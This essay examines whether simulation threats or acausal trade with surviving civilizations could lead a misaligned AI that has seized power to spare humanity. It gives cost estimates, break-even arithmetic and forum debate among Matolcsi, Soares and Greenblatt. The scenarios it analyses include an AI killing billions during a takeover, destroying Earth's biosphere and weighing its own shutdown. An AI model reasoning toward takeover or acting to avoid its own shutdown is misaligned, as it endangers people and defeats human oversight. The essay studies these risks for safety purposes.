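# How much human survival simulation or acausal bargains with an AI would secure

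## The outcomes to tell apart and the bargain on offer

An AI is misaligned when its goals go seriously against what its developers intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over Earth's civilization, against their developers' intentions. Many writers on AI risk expect that humans would not survive a takeover, since an AI indifferent to people would have other uses for the matter and energy that keep them alive. A smaller group, writing mostly on internet forums, disagrees and argues that even a wholly indifferent AI could have a selfish reason to leave people alone. It might be inside a computer simulation whose makers reward mercy, or humans in luckier worlds or distant aliens might give it something it wants in exchange for sparing people. Nobody can test the argument at present, and almost every number in the debate is a personal estimate or an illustration.

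### What can follow a takeover

In a takeover, an AI gains power over humans, who may or may not survive. One possible outcome is extinction, in which every living human dies and no descendants follow. An AI could cause this deliberately or as a side effect of covering the planet with factories.

Another possible outcome is that most people die and some survive. An AI that had to fight for control might kill billions in the process and then have no reason to kill the rest, who could number anywhere from a few thousand to several hundred million.

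Nearly everyone might instead live, but with humans never regaining control over their collective future. This is usually called permanent disempowerment. The term applies equally to the survivors of a mass killing, so a prediction of disempowerment leaves open how many people die.

Lastly, people might persist only as data. An upload is a scan of a person's mind that is run on a computer, and an AI could also store the scans without ever running them. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original, so they will also disagree about whether humanity has survived in a world with uploads but no living human bodies.

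In each of these cases except extinction, someone could reasonably say that the AI had spared humanity. This ambiguity also appears in the debate over survival. David Matolcsi (2024) made a detailed case for survival in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, disputed it in the comments. Soares allowed that aliens might one day buy records of human brains from the AI and do something nice with them, but he still thought that "The AIs will kill us all", with that caveat attached, was a fair summary. An optimist could describe the same future as one in which humanity survived. Matolcsi would pay an AI something even for preserving a remnant of humanity or a set of uploads, though much less than for leaving everyone alone. He set out to refute only the narrow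 claim that an AI would kill literally everyone with a probability above 80%, so someone could accept his refutation and still expect billions of deaths.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Permanent disempowerment would normally count as one even if nobody died, because the AI would hold nearly everything beyond Earth. A person's probability of doom, or p(doom), is their stated chance of a disastrous outcome from AI, but people differ over which disasters they include.

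### The simulation bargain

The bargain begins in a possible future where humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, then spreads over a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that this civilization spend a small fraction of its resources simulating many societies that are about to build artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The simulations only have to fool a young AI, not a mature superintelligence. The young AI would be just clever enough to take over its world and would not yet have had time to build much smarter successors. If computer simulations proved too crude for this, the civilization could set aside physical planets, let life evolve there under a sky of fake stars, and monitor the planets with tiny robots.

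In some of these societies a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators observe what it does next. They hope to see what Matolcsi calls the approved behaviour, in which the AI stabilizes the situation and prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise does the humans no harm. It then rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as much as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology. It must do this before it is clever or well informed enough to expect to discover whether an advanced civilization is simulating it.

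When an AI does all this, the simulators ask their own superintelligent systems whether the self-modification will hold, both for the AI and for any successors it builds. If it will, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes within some constraints against torturing sentient beings. An AI gets no planets if it harms the humans or if it starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself. Testing includes building successors clever enough to see through the deception and beginning large-scale space colonization, which would force the simulators to model a much bigger world. The simulators stop such an AI, and at most give it a server to run on if they think it wrong to shut it down altogether.

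The bargain works mainly because of its timing. An AI in base reality, the physical world that no one is simulating, will probably come to realize where it is, because as it spreads through space it will find it less and less plausible that anyone would bother to simulate so much. By then the rule against harming humans will already be part of its mind, so it will keep the rule even though its original reason for adopting it has gone. The AI also gives up rather little, since it remains free to take the rest of the universe.

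The scheme requires the AI to change its own goals in a way that lasts and also binds smarter successors, so it must solve for itself much of the problem its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi accepts this, but replies that a prudent AI would want such a solution anyway before it built anything smarter than itself, and that the approved behaviour lets it take as long as it needs.

### Why an AI might comply

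The AI's reasoning depends partly on how many AIs are in its position. An AI that has just taken over has the same observations whether it is in base reality or in one of the simulations. If successful civilizations run the scheme, far more AIs have those observations inside simulations than outside them, so the AI should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation.

Matolcsi illustrates the next step with an AI that wants to maximize the number of paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. Such an AI values every planet equally as raw material. Let *p* be its probability that it is in a simulation of the kind just described. If it complies and is in base reality, it loses one planet, Earth. If it complies and is in the simulation, it gains ten. Ignoring the small value of a server, the expected gain from compliance, in planets, is

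10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1,

which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At even odds the AI comes out 4.5 planets ahead. The figure of ten is made up, as Matolcsi says himself, and the simulators could raise both the payment and the number of simulations. The sum also leaves out what the AI loses if protecting Earth slows its expansion into space, which could matter far more than the planet. An AI that cares chiefly about its own survival, or about finishing some large but limited task, has a stronger reason to comply than the paperclip maximizer. One extra planet is of little use to it, and a shutdown would cost it everything.

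An AI could think it may be in a simulation without thinking that the simulators want humans to live. Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to people rather than for something else. Matolcsi answers that an AI wondering who would bother to simulate Earth at just this moment would think first of Earth's own descendants, and that descendants friendly to humans have at least as good a reason to do it as unfriendly AIs have. He also counts published proposals as evidence that the AI can use, and he wrote his post mainly so that a future AI could read it and learn that some humans sincerely mean to carry out the plan. He concedes that the AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different wishes, that friendly humans would no longer stand out, but he finds this unlikely. Both sides rely mostly on intuition, because the answer depends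 on how an AI that does not exist yet would spread its credence over hypotheses that no one can enumerate.

A commenter on the post worried that an AI that has won could run simulations of its own, restoring its younger self's confidence that it can safely do as it pleases. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs inside them. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth. An AI that values all planets equally would gain nothing from such a trade, so he thinks it would struggle to outbid them.

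### The bargain as a trade between worlds

Matolcsi regards the scheme as basically a concrete form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. One party is an AI that has taken over, and the other is a civilization in a surviving branch, another version of history, close to ours or far from it, in which humans kept control and could use resources to save people elsewhere. No goods pass between the two. The AI spares its humans because it predicts that people elsewhere reward AIs that do so. Those people give the reward because they can predict, by running the simulation, which AIs would have spared their humans.

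Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. Many people care a great deal about the survival of Earth but hardly mind having a few planets more or less in a universe full of them, while the paperclip maximizer prefers ten planets to one. So despite the title of his post, Matolcsi denies that the plan involves a trick. He describes it as people in successful worlds giving up planets to rescue people in unlucky ones. Those planets are a real loss, and a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being and thinks it grows in proportion to resources, should reject a deal that gives up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi has some sympathy with that view but would make the deal anyway, because he also does not want his friends and their children to be killed.

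Several commenters, including Soares, thought the simulations added nothing to the trade. An AI that adds up results across every world its choice affects would value a million simulations that each give it ten planets the same as a single one that gives it ten million. Matolcsi agreed about that kind of AI. He kept the simulations because the first AI to seize power might reason less abstractly, and the thought that it is probably in a simulation might then persuade it when a theory of trade between worlds would not.

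Simulation also helps the survivors find out what to offer the AI. Soares pointed out that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and that survivors would have trouble working out what killed people in some other history. If they simulate an AI, they can examine it and give it whatever it values. For the trade without simulated rewards, Matolcsi suggests that the survivors could sample from the range of goals that human-built AIs tend to end up with. Each AI could then expect its goal to be chosen about as often as AIs with that goal win. He is a little worried that this argument is wrong, and would fall back on the simulations if so.

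Finally, nothing forces the survivors to keep their promise. They are already safe by the time it falls due, and the people it was meant to save live in a history they can never visit. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it took only one part in a hundred million of his money. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that a young AI with no idea whether the survivors would keep their word would put the chance at one half and still want the deal. The arithmetic above partly supports this. If an AI in a simulation expects to receive the ten planets only half the time, the probability of simulation above which it does better by complying rises from one in eleven to one in six.

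### Where the idea came from

Matolcsi traces the proposal to Rolf Nelson, who described it in 2007 on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson asked how you could persuade a rogue AI to let you live when you have no power over it, which he called the AI Deterrence Problem. He suggested convincing the AI that a powerful friend of yours may be running the world it sees, and will reward it for kindness and punish it for cruelty. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that certain assumptions give us reason to think we may be in a simulation. He admitted that no human would change course on such grounds, and asked only whether an AI might. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson acknowledged a precursor with a human in the AI's place. The philosopher Adam Elga had argued in 2004 that a rational villain, Dr. Evil, should let himself be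 deterred in a similar way, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with the conclusion. Bostrom later discussed the idea briefly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI*, a text addressed to AIs, lists "Rolf Nelson's attack" in its table of contents.

In an early draft on his blog, Nelson imagined an AI that cares only about a reward signal. It expects a reward of 1 if it takes over with no regard for people, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable autonomy. If it turns out to be in a simulation, ruthlessness earns it 0. Mercy then has the higher expected reward as soon as the AI thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that it is in the simulation. The threshold is so low because mercy reduces the AI's reward by only 0.001, while the penalty takes away all of it. Matolcsi tried to do without the penalty.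 He wants every AI in his simulations to end up glad that it came into existence, partly for moral reasons and partly because he suspects that a clever AI would refuse on principle to give in to threats. Soares did not think Matolcsi had fully succeeded, and held that an AI concerned only with its own experiences would still see a threat and ignore it.

Nelson also listed ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its builders might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, or it might have a goal that explicitly refers to things outside any simulation, so that no reward inside one could tempt it. He thought the plan had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes. Matolcsi is much more hopeful, but he also lists ways it could fail. An AI might treat the argument as a joke and prefer the tangible planet in front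 of it. It might also want something so repugnant that no decent civilization could agree to supply it, which would make a bargain impossible.

### Soares's objection

Two years before Matolcsi's post, Soares argued against a more general hope, that superintelligent AIs would be cooperative by nature and would leave humanity a few stars out of something like courtesy. Some people inferred this from a family of decision theories, or accounts of how an agent should choose, that Soares works with. In these theories, an agent takes into account that others may be predicting its choice. Two such agents can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

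In 2022 Soares replied that this misreads the theory, because such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. Suppose an AI's makers launched it without being able to tell whether it would treat them well. Their decision to launch did not depend on how it would later behave, so under any decision theory the AI gains nothing by treating them well afterwards.

Matolcsi can accept all of this, because his bargain does not rely on generosity. He thinks that Soares refuted weaker schemes, such as simulations run with present-day technology, which an AI would see through, or offers to trade less than half a universe for half of one. In Matolcsi's version, people in worlds where humans won offer ten planets in return for one. Soares then set simulations aside and asked whether surviving branches of humanity, or other kind civilizations, would have enough to offer for a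 human reserve on Earth. He was sceptical. Even if they would have enough, it remains an open question what the bargain would secure if it worked.

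## What keeping humans alive would cost an AI, and who could pay

The bargain is most likely to sway an AI once it has firm control. Before that, killing people might help it win, and few offers could make up for losing. Afterwards, people are no longer a threat, and whether they live depends on how much they hinder the AI's other goals and whether anyone offers it enough in return for sparing them.

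### Deaths from expansion

An AI that wants as much of the universe as possible will want to send out many spacecraft early, and Earth is the only industrial base it starts with. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi grants that the best plan for such an AI might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes, which would probably make Earth uninhabitable. This rapid build-up of factories, energy and spacecraft after a takeover could kill people even if the AI had no particular wish to harm them.

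In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt lists several ways an AI takeover could kill people. The AI's industry might grow large enough to boil the oceans. The AI might take apart the biosphere for energy and materials, or eventually the whole planet. It might also kill people who were only mildly in its way. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the AI had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive. To spare them, the AI would have to build more slowly or build somewhere else, such as Mars, which Matolcsi suggests.

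### The cost as a share of everything

An AI stands to gain so much that what it would give up to keep humans alive is best measured as a share of its reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. Most of the loss would come from delay, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe.

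The loss would be larger if alien civilizations were expanding towards us, because they would take regions that the AI could otherwise have reached first. Matolcsi thinks the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were common enough to be closer, one would already have conquered Earth. A year's delay would then reduce the AI's reach by roughly one light year in 100 million, and he estimates the loss at one part in 100 million at most.

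Greenblatt expects a shorter delay, probably under a month and very likely under a year, and he estimates that keeping people physically alive would take well under one part in a billion of the AI's resources. These two estimates are fairly consistent, since a month's delay at Matolcsi's highest rate would lose about one part in 1.2 billion. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters on a ruined planet, but Greenblatt thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth or less. An AI with a very weak motive might therefore choose the shelters or the uploads and still destroy the biosphere.

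Estimates of what an AI would lose by keeping humans alive are guesses about engineering that nobody has attempted. A commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that an AI unable to convert its home planet into an ideal base would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future. The commenter later agreed that the loss might be small for an AI whose victory was guaranteed, but pointed out that each extra year on Earth gives a rival AI another year to appear. Matolcsi thinks a careful AI might lose almost nothing from the delay, since it would want to be sure of its successors' goals before launching any probes.

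Even if keeping humans alive took very little of an AI's resources, the AI would still need a reason to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell to capture its light. Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault does not give people $77 just because they ask. Yudkowsky also did not think that humans could earn their sunlight by working for the AI, because he saw no reason to expect them to produce more of what it values with that energy than it could produce itself.

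Yudkowsky insisted that his analogy was only meant to answer people who thought the sheer size of the solar system would keep Earth safe. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and an AI could likewise spare Earth if it wanted to. The bargain tries to make the AI want to by having someone else compensate it. A slight fondness for humans, left over from training, would have the same effect without any trade. The sunlight is also a minor part of what the AI would lose by sparing Earth. It comes from one star, and the AI would miss it only once it could build the shell around the sun, whereas a delay at the start would put whole galaxies out of its reach.

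### What survivors would have to pay

Suppose an AI gives up a share *x* of its reachable resources to spare its humans, and people in surviving branches give up a share *y* of theirs. A branch's weight is how much of reality it makes up. Let *r* be the total weight of surviving branches divided by the total weight of branches where an AI took over.

If the takeover branches have a total weight of 1, the surviving branches have a weight of *r*. The AIs that spare their humans give up *x* in total, and they receive *ry* from the survivors. They come out ahead if *ry* is greater than *x*, which means that

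*y* > *x*/*r*.

Soares gave nearly the same test in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He said that if humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(*XY*) exceeds the share of its own universe the AI would lose by preserving the humans. His 1/*X* is a share of all branches, whereas *r* is the ratio of branches where humanity survives to branches where an AI takes over, but the two are almost equal when survival is rare.

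The table applies the rule to three costs, rounded up to one part in 100 million for a year's delay, one in a billion for a preserved Earth and one in a trillion for uploads. The values of *r* are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Weight of surviving branches relative to takeover branches (*r*) | A year's delay | Earth preserved | Uploads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 part in 10 million | 1 part in 100 million | 1 part in 100 billion |
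| 1 in 10 billion | Impossible: 100 times all they own | Impossible: 10 times all they own | 1% |
| 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 38 sextillion | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

In the top row, the survivors could pay for everything with a small fraction of what they own. In the middle row, they could not buy a preserved Earth at the price of a billionth, but they could buy uploads for about 1% of what they own. In the bottom row, even the uploads would cost tens of billions of times what they own.

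The rule assumes that the AI values resources linearly, so twice as much is twice as good. It also assumes that each world has the same amount of resources to offer, that the AI is sure it will receive what it is promised, and that no resources are lost in working out what the AI wants and supplying it. An AI with limited wants could be persuaded with fewer resources. Matolcsi suggests undermining the assumption of equal resources by simulating an Earth in a much smaller universe, so that the AI suspects the world outside has far more than its own. A commenter replied that this would matter only to an AI with a naive decision theory.

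Matolcsi thinks survivors could easily raise one part in ten million of their resources. If they would give no more than that, *r* would have to be at least 0.1 to cover a year's delay, 0.01 to preserve Earth, and one in 100,000 to keep uploads. He also imagines the people alive today dividing the reachable universe equally. Eighty of them could then cover a year's delay from their own shares if survival and takeover had equal weight. At *r* = 0.1, it would take 800 people.

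### Why more simulations may not help

The rule leaves out the number of simulations because the kind of AI it describes considers only the total reward. Splitting the same total among *N* simulated AIs multiplies the odds of being in a simulation by *N* but divides each reward by *N*. In Matolcsi's original arithmetic, more simulations help only because each one adds ten planets to the total.

Soares illustrated this with survivors who make up a billionth of reality and run a trillion convincing simulations. The AI might conclude that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is in one of them. It could still calculate that the survivors own only a billionth as much as it stands to take, which is too little to trade for the universe. Soares had at first misread the proposal as requiring the AI to give up the universe, and he withdrew that part of his objection when Greenblatt pointed out that it would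 give up one planet. He still held that the number of simulations did not matter.

The number of simulations could matter to an AI that does not value resources linearly. If it cares mainly about not being shut down, a million low-compute simulations that each threaten its survival would influence it more than one simulation that offers a large reward.

### Quantum odds and ordinary uncertainty

The table covers more than twenty orders of magnitude in *r*, and people who disagree about *r* can disagree about whether the bargain would save the whole Earth or nothing. The obvious way to estimate *r* is to start from one's own forecast. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of avoiding takeover might put *r* at 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

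Soares thinks this confuses two kinds of probability. The idea of nearby surviving branches comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that when a quantum event could go several ways, it goes each way in a different branch, and the weights of the branches match the probabilities. A forecast of 20% may only express ignorance about something that is the same in every branch. You might give a 50% chance that some distant digit of pi is odd, but the digit is the same in every branch. Soares suspects that humanity's fate is largely settled in a similar way, by how hard it is to align an AI and how far our civilization is from being able to do it. If that is right and an AI does take over, it will do so in almost all the branches that started from the same position.

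To show how quickly this could shrink what the survivors have to offer, he imagined that humanity needed 75 even-odds quantum events to go its way. The surviving branches would then have a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, and he roughly estimated that the survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the losers even if they traded away all their matter. He later explained that he meant 75 as the point at which a star moves out of reach, not as an estimate of humanity's position.

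Matolcsi found a number as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ implausible and thought it conflicted with Soares's choice of career. Quantum accidents over the past few decades helped determine who was born, who fell ill and who ended up working on AI safety. If all these accidents together could change the chance of success by only 2⁻⁷⁵, no individual's work could change it by more, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets than by working on AI safety.

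To quantify the argument, Greenblatt supposed that Soares was 35 and that his existence lowers the chance of takeover by one in 10 billion. A single quantum event around the time of Soares's conception could have decided whether someone like him existed, so one bit of luck 35 years ago should change the outcome in at least one in 10 billion branches. Greenblatt thought that even ten years ago, about ten bits of luck could have spared Soares an illness and given him an extra week of work, which by the same reasoning lowers the risk by about one in 10 trillion. Both numbers are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. But one in 10 billion is the middle row of the table, and Greenblatt acknowledged that it would be a rough position to trade from.

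The argument has a gap, which Greenblatt partly acknowledged. The benefit of Soares's work is an average over how hard alignment might be. His work might help a good deal if alignment is fairly easy and hardly at all if it is very hard. The average benefit could therefore be sizable even if *r* is tiny in the worlds where an AI takes over, which are the only worlds where anyone needs the bargain. Soares made a related point when he said that his reason to act comes from the worlds where his choices make a difference, however many other worlds are already lost.

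He also accepted that the answer depends heavily on the starting date. Seventy-five coin flips beginning 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save humanity, because they could produce a different population. If the flips began now, his best guess was that saving humanity would take more than 75, though he had not thought about it in detail and was open to argument. If they began when people could already hear the AI's factories coming towards them, he thought the survivors would be far too rare to help.

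### Near relatives and distant ones

Survivors who branched off recently are almost the same people as the victims and have the strongest reason to help them. But they may be extremely rare, because whatever killed everyone in one branch probably did the same in similar branches. Survivors who branched off centuries ago, or who belong to other species, should be more common, but they have many more lost populations to care about and no particular reason to favour ours.

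Matolcsi replied that the number of survivors grows along with the number of victims, so the ratio between them is what matters. The rule above works the same way. If distant survivors make up a tenth of the weight of all the populations they want to help, then *r* is 0.1 for that whole group, however many populations it contains. This holds only if the survivors spread their help across the group. If they prefer their own near relatives, everyone else gets less.

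Soares thought that distant survivors would also have trouble identifying which victims to help. Suppose that one human-like civilization in a billion survives. It could choose which of the others to help by tossing quantum coins, so that it helps different ones in different branches. But because it doesn't know which civilizations existed, it can only choose among plausible ones it imagines, and most plausible histories never happened or have almost no weight. He compared the task to working out the positions of the molecules in a gas that was squeezed into the corner of a box long ago and has since spread out. Inventing a realistic arrangement is easy, but so few of them would run backwards into the corner that finding one is very hard.

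In his account, each bit of uncertainty that the survivors cannot remove halves what they can offer any real AI. He guessed that more than 50 bits would remain. A survival rate of one in a billion adds another 30, which takes the total past 75, and the survivors can no longer offer as much as a star is worth.

Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant as the survivors. Suppose half of all civilizations align their AIs, and each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are two simulated AIs for every one that has really taken over, so an AI that knows only this should assign a two-thirds chance to being in a simulation. It also knows details such as the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who built it, but it cannot tell whether these are more typical of real worlds or simulated ones, so they should not change its estimate.

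Neither could persuade the other in the thread, and Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, to be settled by judges they both trusted. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares changed his mind on this point. He agreed that the AIs should accept the trade as long as the simulations were convincing, since AIs as a group would end up with more of what they want. He also saw that survivors might not need to guess, because they could watch for real alien species in their own territory and wait until one was about to launch a misaligned AI. His concession removed the extra penalty for picking the wrong victims but did not settle how rare the survivors are.

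### Insurance among strangers

Greenblatt also considered all the species that might build AI, not only humans. He conservatively guessed that evolved life would end up controlling about 1% of everything and would use one millionth of its resources to save others from being killed. The product is one part in 100 million, which equals Matolcsi's highest estimate of the share lost to a year's delay. Soares was willing to assume the 1%, but he doubted that aliens would use a millionth of their resources on every doomed species instead of concentrating on those most like themselves.

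Such aliens could give up resources to save others out of kindness, but Greenblatt thought they might also do so out of self-interest, as members of an insurance pool. He imagined three planets, each with an independent one-in-two chance of being taken over by an AI, whose species would each give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If they all agree that any species that keeps control of its planet will use some of its resources to save the others, a species dies only if AIs take over all three planets, which reduces its chance of dying from one in two to one in eight.

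But winners no longer need insurance. Greenblatt relied on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning certain facts about its situation. All three species would have wanted to join before learning whether they were competent. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour who wants to join other people's cancer insurance. The others can see the tumour, so paying for his treatment would be charity. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking. Soares did not think the theory requires competent civilizations to ignore what they can easily find out about themselves, and he suggested that they would distrust any contract that became void if they thought about it too hard.

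Greenblatt then restricted the pool to civilizations that look about as competent as ours. He thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of them would fail, even if alignment is quite hard. With *r* at roughly one in a thousand, the survivors would have to give up about one part in a million of their resources to preserve everyone's planets, or one in 100,000 to cover a year's delay. Soares thought these civilizations' failures might be too closely correlated for this to work. Much of his pessimism came from the possibility that the problem is far beyond any civilization like ours, in which case the whole pool would fail together.

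### Rival bidders

Others besides the human survivors may make offers. An AI that wants staples and has lost almost everything in its own branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if a paperclip maximizer elsewhere turns its last planet into staples. Soares expected many offers like this, some of them from branches with more weight than the survivors have.

The survivors only have to outbid those rivals who want Earth in particular or want the AI to hurry. An AI that values resources linearly will accept any trade that leaves it with more, and it can make staples on one planet while leaving people alone on another. Matolcsi thought few AIs would have a special interest in Earth. Greenblatt added that uploads can be copied using almost no resources, so selling them to one buyer need not prevent selling them to another.

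Soares thought the most likely buyers were aliens whom the AI would meet as it spread through space, and who might want its scans of dead humans for reasons other than kindness. After discussions with Matolcsi, he conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that the share of aliens acting under something like an insurance contract was vanishingly small. He still expected the outcome to be weird rather than nice. Such a sale would also achieve much less than Matolcsi hopes for, because it could happen after everyone on Earth has died.

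### Whether survivors would honour the promise

Even survivors with ample resources might prefer to spend them on something else. Soares guessed that one large universe of flourishing people is worth more than two small ones, so the trade would be bad even without transaction costs. Matolcsi replied that the decision need not be unanimous. A small faction could provide the resources for the whole scheme, as long as people in the future hold somewhat varied opinions and can spend their own share as they like.

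A commenter doubted that the payment would seem small to the people making it. At present, an extra dollar means less to the rich than to the poor, partly because people run out of useful things to buy. Future utilitarians who turn resources directly into whatever they value most would not run out, so giving up a hundred-millionth of their wealth would be a larger sacrifice than it sounds to us.

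Survivors might also find a way to help that uses fewer resources. Several commenters asked why survivors should give resources to a distant AI when they could simulate the people it was about to kill, take them out of the simulation and give them a home. If what matters is that these people go on living somewhere, this seems to achieve it without a deal. Someone who cares about the original Earth and its inhabitants, as Matolcsi does, will not accept this substitute, although Matolcsi admitted that his intuitions here were probably incoherent.

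Matolcsi weakened his own promise during the discussion. Another commenter had warned that acausal trade could be dangerous and that it would be wiser to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme later. Matolcsi agreed that nobody should make strong, specific promises before people understand how to deal with blackmail between worlds. But he worried that once he was safe, he would think carefully and conclude that saving the victims was not worth giving up the planets. So he promised to remember how frightening it had been not to know whether humanity would win, and to support the scheme with a significant part of his own resources if it was needed and no new objection had turned up. An AI predicting whether it would be compensated would have to judge how far to rely on such a promise.

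### When a small motive is not enough

An AI has a small motive to spare people if someone compensates it for doing so, or if it cares about them very slightly. The Redwood Research notes describe several situations in which a small motive would not be enough to save them, even though the AI had already won.

The figures above assume that the AI minds a delay only because it gets fewer galaxies. If it were also impatient, valuing the near future much more than the distant future, it would lose far more from a short delay. For example, if it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it a little under 1% of the value it hoped for, and at *r* = 0.1 the survivors would have to pay more than 8% of everything they owned. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about a prize that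 arrives late and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans beforehand.

Several AIs might share control and race one another to expand. A month's delay hardly changes how much of the universe they can reach between them, but an AI that waits while its rivals build could lose much of its own share. If it stood to lose a tenth of its future holdings, survivors at *r* = 0.1 would have to give it everything they had just to make up the loss. If the AIs all agreed to spare Earth, each would again lose little by waiting, so the danger arises when they cannot coordinate.

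An AI might also understand that it had a slight reason to keep humans alive and never act on it. People and organizations are usually bad at pursuing very small goals that have little to do with their main work, even when those goals take few resources, because someone still has to notice them and make arrangements. Greenblatt considers such neglect by an AI plausible but unlikely, and notes that AIs running a huge industrial expansion might handle small priorities better than human organizations do.

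A motive that comes only from the bargain also fails if the AI does not take the argument seriously. Matolcsi guesses that an AI that dismisses hypotheses about simulators would not be capable of the complicated plot needed for a takeover. But he also notes that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception, yet would never be moved by an argument about simulations. Other commenters worried about an AI that accepts such arguments too easily. One of them thought that anyone with a clever story would manipulate such an AI long before it could take over.

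Timing is a problem even for an AI that finds the argument convincing. It has to decide whether to spare people at the start of its expansion, when delay sets it back most and when it may still be poor at predicting what a distant civilization will do. A commenter pointed out that the survivors might know this. If the AI's early choices do not depend on whether they will pay, they gain nothing by paying, and an AI that expects them to reason this way will not expect payment. The commenter thought a clear and binding commitment from humanity might solve the problem, although in the branches where we lose, the commitment would have to come from the survivors elsewhere.

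## Why the bargain does little against deaths during the takeover

All of these failures concern an AI that has already won. If killing people during the takeover would make the AI less likely to lose, sparing them would reduce its chance of gaining the whole universe. A bargain would then have to offer the AI more than that lost chance is worth to it. The lost chance is worth far more than the few galaxies it would lose by waiting a year.

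### Matolcsi's concession

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi lists deaths during the takeover among the ways his hope that an AI would spare humanity could fail. Even an AI that believed his argument might be in a rush, and the quickest and surest way to take over might involve killing a great many people. The AI would expect the simulators to deduct planets from its reward in proportion to the number of dead. But the basic reward is only ten planets, and Matolcsi considers the deduction negligible compared with a better chance of being the first AI to take over.

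Toby Ord's estimate of the loss from a year's delay implies that about 15 billion galaxies are within reach. To an AI that values resources linearly, raising the takeover's chance of success by one percentage point is therefore worth about 150 million galaxies.

The bargain could still discourage killing that doesn't help the AI take over. Matolcsi thinks the AI would probably not attack a small, remote country for no reason, but he doesn't expect his argument to protect a great power whose destruction would bring the AI closer to ruling the world. He says of violence during the takeover that "we probably don't have a good enough bargaining position to prevent that".

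He sums up his own conclusion by quoting the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at roughly 50%. Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but has since become more alarmed. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and had warned, "Most people could die". Neither statement separates deaths during the takeover from deaths afterwards, and the bargain has much less influence over the former.

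### The price of one percentage point

The break-even rule from the previous section, by which survivors have to offer more than *x*/*r* of everything they own, shows how much less. To an AI that values resources linearly, a one-point better chance of winning the universe is worth as much as 1% of the universe for certain, so *x*, the share it gives up by sparing people, is 0.01. If surviving branches have a tenth of the weight of takeover branches, so that *r* is 0.1, the survivors would have to pay

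0.01/0.1 = 0.1,

or about 10% of all they own. To make up for a year's delay after victory, they would pay one part in 10 million. Deterring a lethal strategy that adds a single percentage point to the AI's chances is a million times as expensive.

This assumes that the AI is nearly certain to win even without the killing. If it has only a 50% chance of winning, and the survivors reward only AIs that win, the AI will discount the reward by half, so the survivors will have to offer 20%.

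Matolcsi thought that survivors could easily set aside one part in 10 million of their resources. At *r* = 0.1, this would deter the AI only if killing improved its chances by less than one in 100 million. It is hard to imagine the AI being sure of so small an advantage in a violent struggle for the world. Even if the survivors gave up everything, they could outweigh an advantage of at most ten percentage points, or a tenth of a point if *r* were one in a thousand.

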